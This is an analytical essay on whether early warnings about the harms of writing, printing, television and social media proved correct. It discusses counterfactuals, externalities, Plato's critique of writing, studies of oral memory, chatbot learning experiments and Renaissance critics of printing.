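# Can the harms of a new technology be judged early? The record from writing, printing and the internet

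## What it means for an early warning to be right

An early warning is a prediction of harm that someone makes before anyone can observe a technology's wider effects. People have predicted harm from technologies for storing and spreading information for about as long as those technologies have existed. In Athens in the fourth century BC, Plato gave the character Socrates a speech against writing. Scholars complained about the printing press, and teachers and parents complained about radio and television. Psychologists are still arguing over how social media affects adolescents.

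Writers who look back on these warnings disagree about whether the critics were right, even though several of the warnings can now be checked against decades or centuries of evidence. Vaughan Bell, in a 2010 article for Slate, went from Socrates through sixteenth-century complaints about print to radio, television and Facebook, and argued that each generation repeats the same alarm under a new label. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *Mind Over Mass Media*, wrote that such panics "often fail basic reality checks". But the blogger algon33 considered a similar list (books, television, coffee houses, textile machinery) and concluded that "the doomers were right", since books did devalue memorisation and machines did put textile workers out of work. Nicholas Carr (2008), in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, quoted Clay Shirky of New York University making a similar point: "Most of the arguments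 made against the printing press were correct, even prescient."

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "right". Pinker checks whether society as a whole got worse in the years when critics were complaining, while the blogger checks whether the specific thing people feared happened. Both findings can be true of the same technology. The remaining dispute is about evidence, mostly about whether the technology caused the changes that followed it.

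### Cause, comparison and people outside the bargain

Saying that a technology caused a change means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the technology. Nobody can observe the second case, which is called the counterfactual. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's guide for general readers to that year's economics prize, gives this as the basic reason why questions of cause and effect are hard.

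As a reality check on warnings about new media, Pinker points out that crime was falling to record lows in the 1950s, when critics blamed comic books for delinquency, and that IQ scores rose throughout the decades of television and rock videos. These trends count against predictions of a harm large enough to outweigh every other influence on crime or intelligence. They do not rule out a smaller harm, because crime might have fallen further without the comics. On the other side, algon33 writes that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but likewise offers no comparison with people who had neither, and no measurement of reading.

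Researchers can sometimes approximate the missing comparison with a natural experiment, which uses the uneven or accidental spread of a technology to compare similar people or places with and without it. Economists study policies the same way. In the best-known example on the Nobel Prize page, two economists compared fast-food jobs on either side of the border between New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in the early 1990s, and Pennsylvania, which did not.

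Television reached American cities in different years, partly because the federal regulator stopped issuing station licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it dealt with interference between broadcasters. Children of the same age grew up with or without television depending on where they lived. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) took the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils from a 1965 survey and compared pupils of different ages within the same area, which removes fixed differences between cities. They found that each extra year of television before school age raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny amount, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. Earlier research had found that young children who watched more television later did worse at school, but most of those studies compared heavy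 viewers with light viewers, who may differ in many other ways.

The result does not show that television was harmless overall. Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that they measured only long-run effects of preschool viewing, and only of 1950s programmes. The method also detects only effects that differ between the places compared. It would miss any effect of television on national politics that was shared by cities without a station.

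That kind of spillover is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make, sell or choose to use the technology. Pollution is the standard example. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes a factory owner who weighs only the factory's own costs and profits, while the homeowner near the smokestack bears part of the damage. Externalities can also be benefits, as when one company's research helps others make discoveries.

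Externalities matter for judging warnings because they can leave people worse off with a product even when millions choose to use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, described in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked students what payment they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks, and told them that a randomly drawn offer might later make the choice real, so that students had a reason to answer honestly. Users wanted $55 on average if everyone else stayed on the app, but only $39 if the other participants at their university were also being asked to leave. Users would have paid $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for all participating students, including themselves, and 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would have paid something.

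So the same students valued access to TikTok and wished it didn't exist, because being the only person without it differs from living on a campus where nobody has it. A study that pays individuals to quit measures only the value of access while everyone else keeps it. The finding is weaker for Instagram, where users would have paid an average of $6 to switch the app off for everyone and fewer than half attached a negative value to it. The experiment also covered only college students over four weeks, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about everybody else. An earlier paper on the experiment, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), reports that the standard measure of consumer welfare was positive for the two platforms, but the measure that allowed for effects on nonusers was negative.

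### Four questions

With these ideas in hand, the question of whether a warning was right divides into four:

1. Did the predicted change happen?
2. Did the technology cause it?
3. How large was it?
4. Was it a loss, and by whose values?

A warning can be right about the direction of an effect but wrong about its size. Suppose a town gets its first telephone exchange, and the minister warns that neighbours will stop visiting one another. The average household makes 40 visits a year at the time and 30 ten years later. In a similar town without telephones, visits fall from 40 to 32 over the same period. Eight of the ten lost visits would probably have been lost anyway, so the telephone accounts for only two, a twentieth of the original number. The minister was right that the telephone would reduce visiting, but he greatly overestimated the reduction.

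Now suppose that visits over the hill stayed at 40, so that the telephone accounts for all ten. The households with telephones report that they talk every week to sisters and cousins whom they used to see at Christmas, and that they would not go back. The minister valued a visit because the visitor sat down, ate and saw how the family was living, and by that standard the town has lost something. By the households' own standard it has gained. Counting visits more carefully will not settle the matter. (There may also be an old man who cannot afford a telephone and now has fewer callers. He bears an externality, whatever the telephone's users prefer.)

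The fourth question comes up often with real warnings. According to a complaint that Scott Alexander discusses on his blog Astral Codex Ten, monarchs once feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution. He notes that coffee-house organising did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. Whether that was a harm depends on whether one asks a king or a republican. The blogger's list raises the same question. algon33 judges the old technologies worth having "in my view", but adds that the ancients would probably find modern lives impoverished, since few people now recite poetry or sing together for entertainment.

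Early warnings are also hard to judge because the people who gave them often didn't say how large the harm would be. As algon33 observes, people tended to say that coffee houses would destroy society when they could have said that coffee houses would breed rebels. Evidence can support or undermine the claim about rebels, but the claim about destroying society is so vague that supporters and opponents can both claim they were right.

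### Four outcomes

We can classify each possible harm by whether anyone warned of it early and whether it turned out to be real. This includes the harms that nobody predicted, which we would miss if we only sorted warnings by whether they came true.

| | Serious harm came, or would have come if nobody had acted | No serious harm, whether or not anybody acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned of it** | Correct warning | False alarm |
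| **Nobody notable warned of it** | Missed harm | Correct silence |

The columns are worded to avoid counting a warning as wrong when people heeded it and prevented the harm. Such a warning will look foolish afterwards, but it was correct. "False alarm" should mean a warning of harm that would not have come even if everyone had ignored it. Acid rain is an example of the confusion. Several writers in the 1990s cited it as an environmental scare without substance. But Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, cite a 1996 American federal assessment that found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir forests and predicted more if the pollution did not fall.

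False alarms occur, and acting on them can be harmful. Hansen and Tickner count the American response to swine flu in 1976 as a false alarm, and report that the measures taken led to some deaths.

The rows of the table above record whether somebody foresaw the harm, not whether anybody listened. Hansen and Tickner use "false negative" for a case where early warnings existed but no preventive action followed. In the table, that is a correct warning that people ignored. A missed harm is one that arrived without a notable early warning, or after warnings about something else. A single technology can appear in several cells because its critics may have been wrong about one danger, right about another and missed a third.

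Some warnings can't yet be judged right or wrong. Hansen and Tickner classed about a third of the alleged false alarms they examined as cases where "the jury is still out", and argue that people had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who attacks a new technology may be claiming that it will cause a particular harm, that it will do more harm than good, or that somebody should restrict it. People arguing about past warnings switch between these claims, usually without noticing.

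Carr separates the particular harm from the overall balance. He says Socrates "wasn't wrong" about writing, since it did often have the effects he feared, but was "shortsighted" because he could not foresee how much writing would do to spread information and new ideas. The evidence on memory may be less clear than Carr makes it sound, but his reasoning is valid. If a technology brings benefits worth 100 and a loss worth 10, the net benefit is 90, but the loss still occurred. To refute a warning about the loss, a defender has to show that the loss did not occur, that the technology did not cause it or that it was trivial.

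The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Cheaper cloth did not compensate weavers whose wages fell. Averages can hide similar differences. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the most favourable effects of television among children whose mothers had less schooling or whose families did not speak English at home. They thought the effects might even be negative for children from homes rich in other activities, so a worried parent in such a home would learn little from the average.

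None of this lets a critic conclude from a proven harm that the technology is bad overall. That conclusion also requires an account of the benefits, including those nobody had thought of when the critic wrote.

The case for restriction also needs some reason to think that a rule would work and would do less harm than it prevents. Bursztyn and colleagues treat their experiment and its policy uses as separate matters. They consider taxes, broad restrictions, antitrust action and narrower rules on design, and find the clearest support for limits on features that play on users' fear of missing out. Evidence that a technology's effects are still uncertain can't replace this argument, because people draw opposite conclusions from it. RAND's *The Information Age and the Printing Press* argues that the important effects of printing took more than a century to become clear, that those of the internet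 may take decades, and that governments should therefore leave the internet unregulated. Hansen and Tickner treat uncertainty about health hazards as a reason to act early. If the Collingridge dilemma is correct, waiting has its own disadvantage, because a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are known.

### Which warnings can be checked

To test an old warning, a historian needs a surviving text that states it and later evidence that bears on it. This report examines warnings about writing, printing, radio, comics, television, the internet and social media because they meet both conditions, though to differing degrees. These conditions also bias the selection. Texts survive because their authors were famous, or because later readers found them absurdly wrong or surprisingly accurate. A dull warning that turned out half right is unlikely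 to be quoted, and people who were right to say nothing left no text to examine.

A collection of this kind cannot give an error rate, such as the share of all warnings that prove false. Two reviews of health warnings show how much such a figure can depend on the choice of cases. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University re-examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in the 1970s. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13, or about 42%, mistaken. Hansen and Tickner began with 88 cases that other people had already called false alarms, and accepted only four as false alarms. They counted a case only if a government had imposed rules and later science gave high confidence that the suspected danger was absent. They therefore excluded the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic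 cancer, because no regulator had acted on it.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers. Their count does not support that, because they searched for alleged false alarms but not for neglected dangers. Alexander, discussing people who cite one past scare to dismiss a new one, makes the underlying point that a case chosen to support an argument is almost no evidence of how often warnings fail. Only an unbiased survey of everything people had worried about would begin to show that, and nobody has made one for information technologies.

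## Writing: Plato's warning about memory and understanding

The best-known attack on writing is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC in which Socrates and his friend Phaedrus discuss love and then the art of making speeches. Near the end (274c to 277a in the standard page numbering), Socrates asks when it is proper to write and begins his answer with a story about Egypt.

In Plato's story, the god Theuth shows his inventions, including writing, to King Thamus and urges him to pass them on to the Egyptians. Theuth promises that writing will make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is a poor judge of its effects, because he is as fond of it as a father, and that writing will do the reverse. People who learn it will trust marks outside themselves and stop practising their memories. "You have not discovered a potion for remembering,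 but for reminding," he tells Theuth, in the translation in New Learning Online's *Socrates on the Forgetfulness that Comes with Writing*. He adds that people who learn to write will hear many things without a teacher, believe they know a great deal when they know almost nothing, and be hard to get along with.

Socrates then adds two complaints of his own. Written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when anyone asks them a question. A text also reaches both people who understand it and people who have no business with it, and it needs its author to defend it. Socrates prefers the living speech that a teacher plants in a learner's soul, which he says can defend itself and knows when to keep quiet. He compares someone with real knowledge to a sensible farmer, who sows the seed he cares about in proper soil and waits eight months rather than forcing it to bloom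 in eight days. Such a person will write only as a pastime and to store up reminders for old age.

The passage therefore contains four charges:

1. Memory will decay because people stop using it.
2. Readers will seem wise without being wise.
3. A text cannot answer questions.
4. A text reaches readers it does not suit.

The charges about memory and false wisdom are predictions about people that evidence could refute. The other two charges describe features of texts. Few people dispute that texts have those features, so the argument is over how much they matter.

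### A late warning, from a man who wrote

Plato's warning was not strictly an early one. Greeks had been writing with an alphabet since about the eighth century BC, some four centuries before he wrote the *Phaedrus*, and Egyptians had been writing for far longer. Some of writing's wider effects were still to come, since the use of books in teaching was newer than the alphabet and still growing. Plato could observe literate people all around him, but he sets the prediction in a mythical past, and no speaker in the passage cites an Athenian whose memory had decayed.

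Scholars also dispute whether Plato agreed with the critique, since he put it in writing. Yuzwa, in *Speaking of the Written Word*, reports several readings. L. A. Kosman points out that Plato never speaks in his own dialogues and argues that none of the characters is his spokesman. Thomas Szlezák treats the critique as Plato's own, and as a key to how all the dialogues work. Ronna Burger thinks the *Phaedrus* acknowledges that it can't replace live thinking and tries to provoke such thinking in the reader. In Templeton Ideas' *Plato Warned Us About ChatGPT*, the philosopher Elay Shech follows his teacher David Roochnik in holding a similar view, that Plato took the critique seriously but believed dialogues could get round it. On this reading, Plato sometimes gives Socrates weak arguments on purpose so that an alert reader will object.

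The text supports only a limited criticism of writing. Socrates allows writing as a reminder, and earlier in the dialogue he says that writing speeches is shameful only when people do it badly. But he denies that a text can teach someone who does not already know the subject. That claim can be tested whoever held it. Socrates makes much the same point when Phaedrus teases him for inventing Egyptian stories. He replies that Phaedrus should ask whether the king was right rather than where the story came from.

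### What people remembered without writing

To test the charge about memory, we need some idea of what memory was like before writing. European travellers often described it as astonishing. The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky repeats a report from Queensland that singers living over a hundred kilometres apart reproduced a song cycle lasting more than five nights with "amazing accuracy". If such reports are right, literate people have lost a great deal of this ability. But as Walter Ong pointed out in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), nobody could have checked them. Without a text or a sound recording, a listener cannot compare one recital with another.

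In the 1930s the American scholar Milman Parry and his assistant Albert Lord recorded singers of epic in Yugoslavia, most of whom could not read. Parry had already argued that the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* consist largely of formulas, ready-made phrases that fit the metre, so that a poet could produce thousands of correct lines without memorising them. One singer, Đemo Zogić, told the interviewer that he had picked up a song in a single night from another singer, Sulejman Makić, and could repeat it "word for word, and line for line". He said he would sing it the same way in twenty years. In *The Singer of Tales*, Lord (1960) compared the two men's recorded versions and found the same story in different words. He did not think Zogić was lying, because the singers had no clear idea of what a word or a line was and used "word for word" as an emphatic way of saying "like".

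These men's skill was still remarkable. According to *Does literacy remove your ability to be a bard as good as Homer?*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, the singer Avdo Međedović heard a song of 2,294 lines once, at Lord's request, and sang it back in 6,313 lines. He was composing quickly on a remembered plot, which is a different skill from reciting a text. Lord writes in a later chapter, *Songs and the Song*, that the singer's idea of a stable song does not include the wording.

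Anthropologists found similar variation elsewhere. Among the LoDagaa of northern Ghana, everyone knows an invocation of about a dozen lines, and listeners would correct Jack Goody when he recited it wrongly. Yet the wording on his tapes changed from one recital to the next, even when the same person spoke. In South Africa, Jeff Opland found that when poets tried to repeat a poem exactly, their wording matched other versions by at least sixty per cent, which Ong notes would be a low score for a school recitation. In *Memory in Oral Tradition*, Goody (1998) concluded that exact recall is generally harder in cultures without writing, partly because people there seldom have a reason to attempt it.

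The British psychologist Ian Hunter went further in a passage that opens *Bede, monastic grammatica and reminiscence* (1992), a chapter in a history of medieval memory. He argues that lengthy verbatim recall, which he defined as recalling 50 words or more in order and without error, is an adaptation to written text and does not arise where text is unknown. In his view, people who credit non-literate cultures with this ability are projecting their own habits.

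A single good counterexample would refute such a sweeping claim, and Ong lists three candidates. In 1970, a ritual specialist among the Cuna, off the coast of Panama, was recorded teaching a long puberty chant, and in 1979 he matched the transcript sound for sound. Somali poets compose in private, word for word, in a metre so strict that the words are hard to change. Japanese masters drill apprentices for years in chanting *The Tale of the Heike*, though the masters make changes without noticing. Somalia and Japan both had writing, however, so the Cuna chant is the strongest case against Hunter.

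The Indian Vedas may be another exception. A commenter on Language Log's *The stupendous powers of memorization in the Indian tradition* (2020) recalls a Sanskrit professor saying that nineteenth-century editors found only a dozen or so differences among all the manuscripts they examined. This is hearsay, and agreement between manuscripts can't show how stable the hymns were in the centuries before anyone wrote them down. A contributor to an Indology mailing list, in *epics and oral traditions*, notes that the verified feats of memorising large texts come from literate societies, even where neither teacher nor pupil consults a text. Hunter seems to be right in general but is probably too strict in allowing no exceptions.

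Given this evidence, whether writing weakened memory depends on what memory means. Writing seems to have made it more common to memorize long passages word for word. In the *Phaedrus*, for example, Phaedrus has been trying to learn a written speech by heart and arrives with it hidden under his cloak. But writing probably did reduce people's ability to remember their people's stories and family histories and recite them on demand. Few literate people could match the Māori who, according to *Knowledge and Power in Oral Cultures*, can recite 800 years of genealogy.

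Lord even found that learning to read ruined singers. Thamus blames lack of practice, but Lord thought that once singers had the idea of a correct, fixed text, they began to reproduce songs and stopped composing them. The folklorist Bruce Rosenberg objects that few societies are wholly oral or wholly literate, and Lord's own interviews show the two overlapping. Šaban Rahmanović, who could not read, learned his songs from a printed collection that other people read aloud to him. Lord thought the book affected him no more than hearing another singer would have.

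### Separating reading from school

Yugoslav singers differed from literate city people in more than reading: they did different work, spent their evenings differently, and most had not been to school. Earlier research on literacy and thinking had the same weakness of comparing groups that differed in more than literacy. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria asked villagers in Central Asia questions about categories and logic, and people with some schooling answered very differently from those with none. Ong, who relied on Luria's work, conceded that these were schoolroom questions, close to the items in intelligence tests. In *Culture and Memory*, Cole and Gay (1972) asked more generally whether people given the same material to think about handle it differently because of the training their culture provides.

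In the 1970s Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom had learned to read without going to school. The Vai have their own script, which one of them invented in the nineteenth century. People learned it from friends or relatives and used it for letters and personal records. Other Vai learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic schools, some learned English in government or mission schools, and many could not read at all. Scribner and Cole gave all these groups the same tests of memory, sorting and reasoning, and published the results as *The Psychology of Literacy* in 1981.

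English schooling made the most difference, especially when people had to explain their answers. Reading the Vai script brought no general change in thinking, but it helped with a few tasks that resembled its everyday uses, such as explaining a game to somebody who couldn't see it, which is like writing a letter. The Qur'anic students were better at recalling a list that grew by one word each round, much as a pupil builds up a passage of scripture, but they had no advantage in recalling an ordinary list.

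People who could read and write had memories about as good as those of neighbours who could not, which counts against Thamus's warning that writing would weaken memory. But the study doesn't rule out his claim, because there were no libraries of works in the Vai script. Somebody who writes a few letters a month still has to remember most things. The result might be different in a society that keeps its laws, medicine and poetry on paper.

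Brain imaging shows that learning to read does change people, though in other ways. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported scans of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 as children. In better readers, an area on the underside of the brain's left half responded more strongly to written words, and the areas that process speech responded more strongly to spoken language. Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults. The same area responded slightly less to faces in good readers, which suggests that reading takes over some space from older uses. The team did not show that readers recognise faces worse, and the study did not test whether literacy weakens memory. It also compared existing groups, who differed in income and schooling as well as reading.

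### Notes, search engines and maps

Thamus's explanation was that people who can look something up will not bother to remember it. Psychologists now call this cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid, such as a note or a search engine, in place of one's own memory or reasoning. Offloading is easier to study than the arrival of the alphabet because an experimenter can give the aid to some people and withhold it from others.

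*Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, reported experiments on how people remember information when a computer can store it for them. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself. A third tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer some, participants were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them.

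That third result did not hold up in 2018, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from Science and Nature with larger samples. Thirteen replicated, and the colour-naming experiment was among the eight that did not. The team did not repeat the experiments with saved files, so the failure doesn't refute them, but it does make a single small study from the same paper a weak basis for any large claim.

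Even if the saved-file result is sound, it shows people forgetting particular facts that they expect to find again, whereas Thamus predicted that the ability to remember would itself decline. The evidence for that decline is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review that treats literacy as the original case of offloading, cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory. In a three-year follow-up of only 13 drivers, heavier use went with a steeper decline. The review also cites two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving.

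One possible explanation is that an aid does harm when people use it instead of learning a skill, but does little harm once they have learned it. *The Memory Paradox* (2025), which defends memorised knowledge in schools, makes this distinction and counts writing as a useful kind of offloading. The calculator results fit this explanation, provided the pupils were also being taught arithmetic. But the explanation came after most of the evidence, and it would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict a new result.

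Offloading memory also brings the risk that someone could change the record without our noticing. Thamus only hinted at this when he complained that written signs belong to others. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the saved list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

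### Seeming wise, and texts that answer back

Nobody has measured whether books made ancient readers overrate their own knowledge. The closest modern evidence concerns chatbots, and several writers have drawn the comparison with Plato. Marinaccio (2026) thinks Thamus's prediction was perhaps premature for books but applies to AI. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that writing "did not hollow out memory so much as externalize and extend it", and count Socrates's warning among a long series of predictions that proved wrong. But Thamus objected to moving memory outside the person, so their account partly agrees with his. They see a bigger difference with AI, which can carry out the reasoning as well as store its results.

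Some of the best evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat a short exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only books and notes, with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

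Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books, and then 17% lower in the exam. In an early draft of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the pupils with books averaged about 32 marks out of 100 in the exam and the chatbot users about five fewer. The chatbot users did not think they had learned less. Pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam, but believed they had done significantly better. Both chatbot groups overrated what they had learned, much as Thamus said readers would. The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show how long the loss lasts.

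The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors may not explain the result. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss with a newer chatbot that was given the correct solutions. Adults worked on fraction problems with or without its help, and then everyone did three without help. In the first experiment, the group that had used AI solved 57% of those three problems and the other group solved 74%. Weak participants were more likely to be excluded from the group without AI, which exaggerated the gap. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this, and the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%.

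Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in ten years of records from an American online mathematics course. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are much harder to paste. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The odds of a right answer on word problems rose by 85% in unsupervised tests but fell by 25% in supervised tests, where a student who used to get 60% right would now get about 53%. The estimate for supervised tests is based on 6,698 answers and is compatible with a fall of between 2% and 44%, and the records do not show which students used AI. Still, this is a clear case of scores going up while knowledge goes down.

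The chatbot experiments also bear on the charge that texts can't answer questions. Books still can't, though readers have always been able to ask a teacher or write to the author. Shech thinks chatbots solve the problem, since a student can question them and demand reasons, which makes them more like a Platonic dialogue than a book. But the ordinary chatbot in Turkey answered every question and its users learned less. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help.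 Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than those without help. Socrates wanted speech that could answer questions but also stay silent when it should, and withholding the answer does seem to matter for learning.

Plato's Socrates also complains that texts reach unsuitable readers. They do, but most people now consider this an advantage, because somebody with no access to a good teacher can still read a good book. The complaint also seems inconsistent with Socrates's own habit of talking philosophy with anyone he met. Yuzwa suggests a milder reading, that an author can't adjust to the reader as a speaker can to a listener. On that reading, he was right about a real disadvantage of writing, though people who would otherwise have had no teacher would gladly accept it.

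### Writing and the state

A more serious harm of writing, which nobody in the *Phaedrus* mentions, may be its use to dominate people. In *Tristes Tropiques* (1955) the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss describes handing out paper and pencils to a group of Nambikwara in Brazil, who had no writing. Most of them drew wavy lines. Their chief covered a sheet with lines and pretended to read from it, as if it listed the gifts that each person was to receive. He could not write, but he had grasped that writing could give him authority. Lévi-Strauss concluded that the main early use of writing was to help some people dominate and enslave others. He pointed out that farming, pottery and weaving came before writing, so it can't have been necessary for such advances, and that cities, empires and social ranks regularly came with it.

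The political scientist James Scott proposed a more exact mechanism for this idea in *Against the Grain* (2017). Early states depended on grain, which ripens at a known time and is easy to measure, store and seize. To tax it, officials needed lists of fields, harvests and workers. Scott stresses that scribes in Mesopotamia used writing for bookkeeping for more than five hundred years before anyone used it for literature. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), he had suggested that some hill peoples of Southeast Asia gave up writing, or never took it up, partly to stay out of reach of states. He admitted this was speculative, and people who gave up writing would have left no written record of their reasons.

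If Lévi-Strauss and Scott are right, much of the damage from writing was an externality, because farmers who couldn't read still paid the taxes recorded on written lists. Judging by surviving texts, it would also be a missed harm, though the people most likely to have complained could not write.

There are good objections to Lévi-Strauss's argument. The Inca governed millions of people and organised their labour with knotted cords, so a large state can manage without writing in the usual sense. Clay tablets survive better than most other writing materials, which may make early writing look more bureaucratic than it was. Jacques Derrida argued in *Of Grammatology* (1967) that Lévi-Strauss's own account shows rank and violence among the Nambikwara before writing arrived.

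Greek history supports both sides. Scribes used the older Greek script, Linear B, mainly for palace accounts, and it disappeared when the palaces fell in about 1200 BC, as Scott would expect. The alphabet came centuries later, when there were no palaces to keep accounts for, and many of its oldest surviving inscriptions are names, marks of ownership and lines of verse. The Vai script in Liberia also spread without tax officials. Some rulers used writing to control people much more effectively, but the broader claim that writing chiefly served domination fits Mesopotamia far better than Greece or Liberia.

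### The verdict on Thamus

The predicted change partly happened. People came to keep in texts much of what they had once memorised, and some skills, such as composing epic aloud, became rare. But there is no good evidence that the general ability to remember declined, and exact recall of long passages probably became more common. Carr's judgement that Socrates "wasn't wrong" is therefore too generous on memory, while algon33's narrower claim, that books devalued memorisation, holds up. The charge of false wisdom remains unproven for books. It has real support in the case of chatbots, but they can do a student's homework, which books seldom can.

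Writing is almost certainly the cause of the move from memory to text, since the move could not have happened without it. It is harder to say that writing caused the loss of particular skills. In Yugoslavia, schools and printed songbooks arrived along with literacy, and nobody has a comparison that separates them. (Whether the internet has since changed how people read is a separate question.)

The Vai results suggest that the effect of literacy alone on a person's general memory is too small to notice. The effect on what people bother to memorize could be very large, but nobody can measure it for Athens.

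Whether that was a loss depends on why a trained memory is valued. If the value lies in what memory supplies, people have gained enormously, because a library holds more than any singer could. But someone who thinks a poem becomes part of a person only by being learned by heart can accept every finding here and still side with Thamus. Most people who now judge the case grew up with books and never had such a memory to lose. Their preference for the library may be an effect of writing, a case of value change, and it is weak evidence that Thamus would have been wrong to mind the loss.

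## Printing: complaints about errors, morals and too many books

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450, and presses reached Rome and Venice in the 1460s. The first critics of printing responded when it was only about twenty years old, whereas Plato criticised writing some four centuries after the Greek alphabet appeared. Most educated people who commented on printing were delighted. In *The war against printing*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Alexander Lee quotes an Italian bishop who called it a "holy art", and a writer from Pavia who thought humanity owed as much to the inventors of printing as to the people who worked out how to bake bread.

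### The critics, from Perotti to Baillet

That bishop, Giovanni Andrea Bussi, also edited the book that provoked the first known attack. In 1470 two German printers in Rome published his edition of Pliny's *Natural History*, a first-century encyclopaedia. Niccolò Perotti, an archbishop and Latin scholar, found it full of errors. According to the historian Martin Davies, quoted in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, Perotti had thought printing a great gift to mankind until he realised that men of little learning could now print hundreds of copies of whatever they liked. He had himself in mind when he proposed that the pope appoint a competent scholar to supervise all printing in Rome.

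Perotti wrote his letter to Francesco Guarneri, although popular accounts say he wrote to the pope in 1471. The date is uncertain. One scholar dated the letter to just before 1473 and read it as an advertisement for Perotti's own edition of Pliny. Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, argues for an earlier date because Perotti flatters a cardinal whose influence depended on his uncle, Pope Paul II, who died in 1471.

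Filippo de Strata objected to printing itself. He copied books in a religious house on the island of Murano, and between August 1473 and December 1474 he sent verses to the Doge, the chief magistrate of Venice, asking him to suppress the presses. In the verses, translated in History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing*, he complains that printers sell so cheaply that honest scribes starve. He also complains that young people buy love poetry, that a girl reads Ovid "to learn sinfulness", and that uneducated men set themselves up as teachers. De Strata hardly hid his motive, since he counted himself among the scribes whom printers had driven out and enclosed a handwritten book in the hope of a reward.

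*Litre de stampa son caliginose* (Delloso, 2015) reports from newly found manuscripts that de Strata also feared mistakes in sacred texts and believed that pupils absorb a text only by copying it. Delloso calls de Strata's attack the first negative reaction to printing by any member of the Church, but this overlooks Archbishop Perotti, unless one counts only objections to the technology itself.

Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, also defended copying by hand. In *De laude scriptorum* ("In Praise of Scribes"), written in 1492, he urged monks to keep copying because the work saved them from idleness and fixed holy words in their minds. He predicted that writing on parchment would last a thousand years, while a printed book, because it was made of paper, might last two hundred. But he did not oppose the press. He had the treatise printed, and elsewhere he praised printing as a wonderful art.

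Erasmus of Rotterdam owed a great deal of his fame to printing, but he complained about printers in his *Adages*, a collection of proverbs with commentary that he kept enlarging. He wrote that they filled the world with books that were "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libelous, mad, impious and subversive", as quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500* (2010). He thought there were so many books that even useful ones lost their value. The Harvard historian Ann Blair quotes him in *Information Overload, the Early Years*: "Is there anywhere on earth exempt from these swarms of new books?"

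Later critics worried more about quantity. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to deal with it. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet warned that the growing number of books might make the coming centuries as barbarous as those after the fall of Rome, unless people separated the books worth keeping from the rest. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, traces both remarks to prefaces. Gesner was introducing a catalogue of all known books, and Baillet a nine-volume collection of judgements on authors, so each was describing a problem that his own book was meant to solve.

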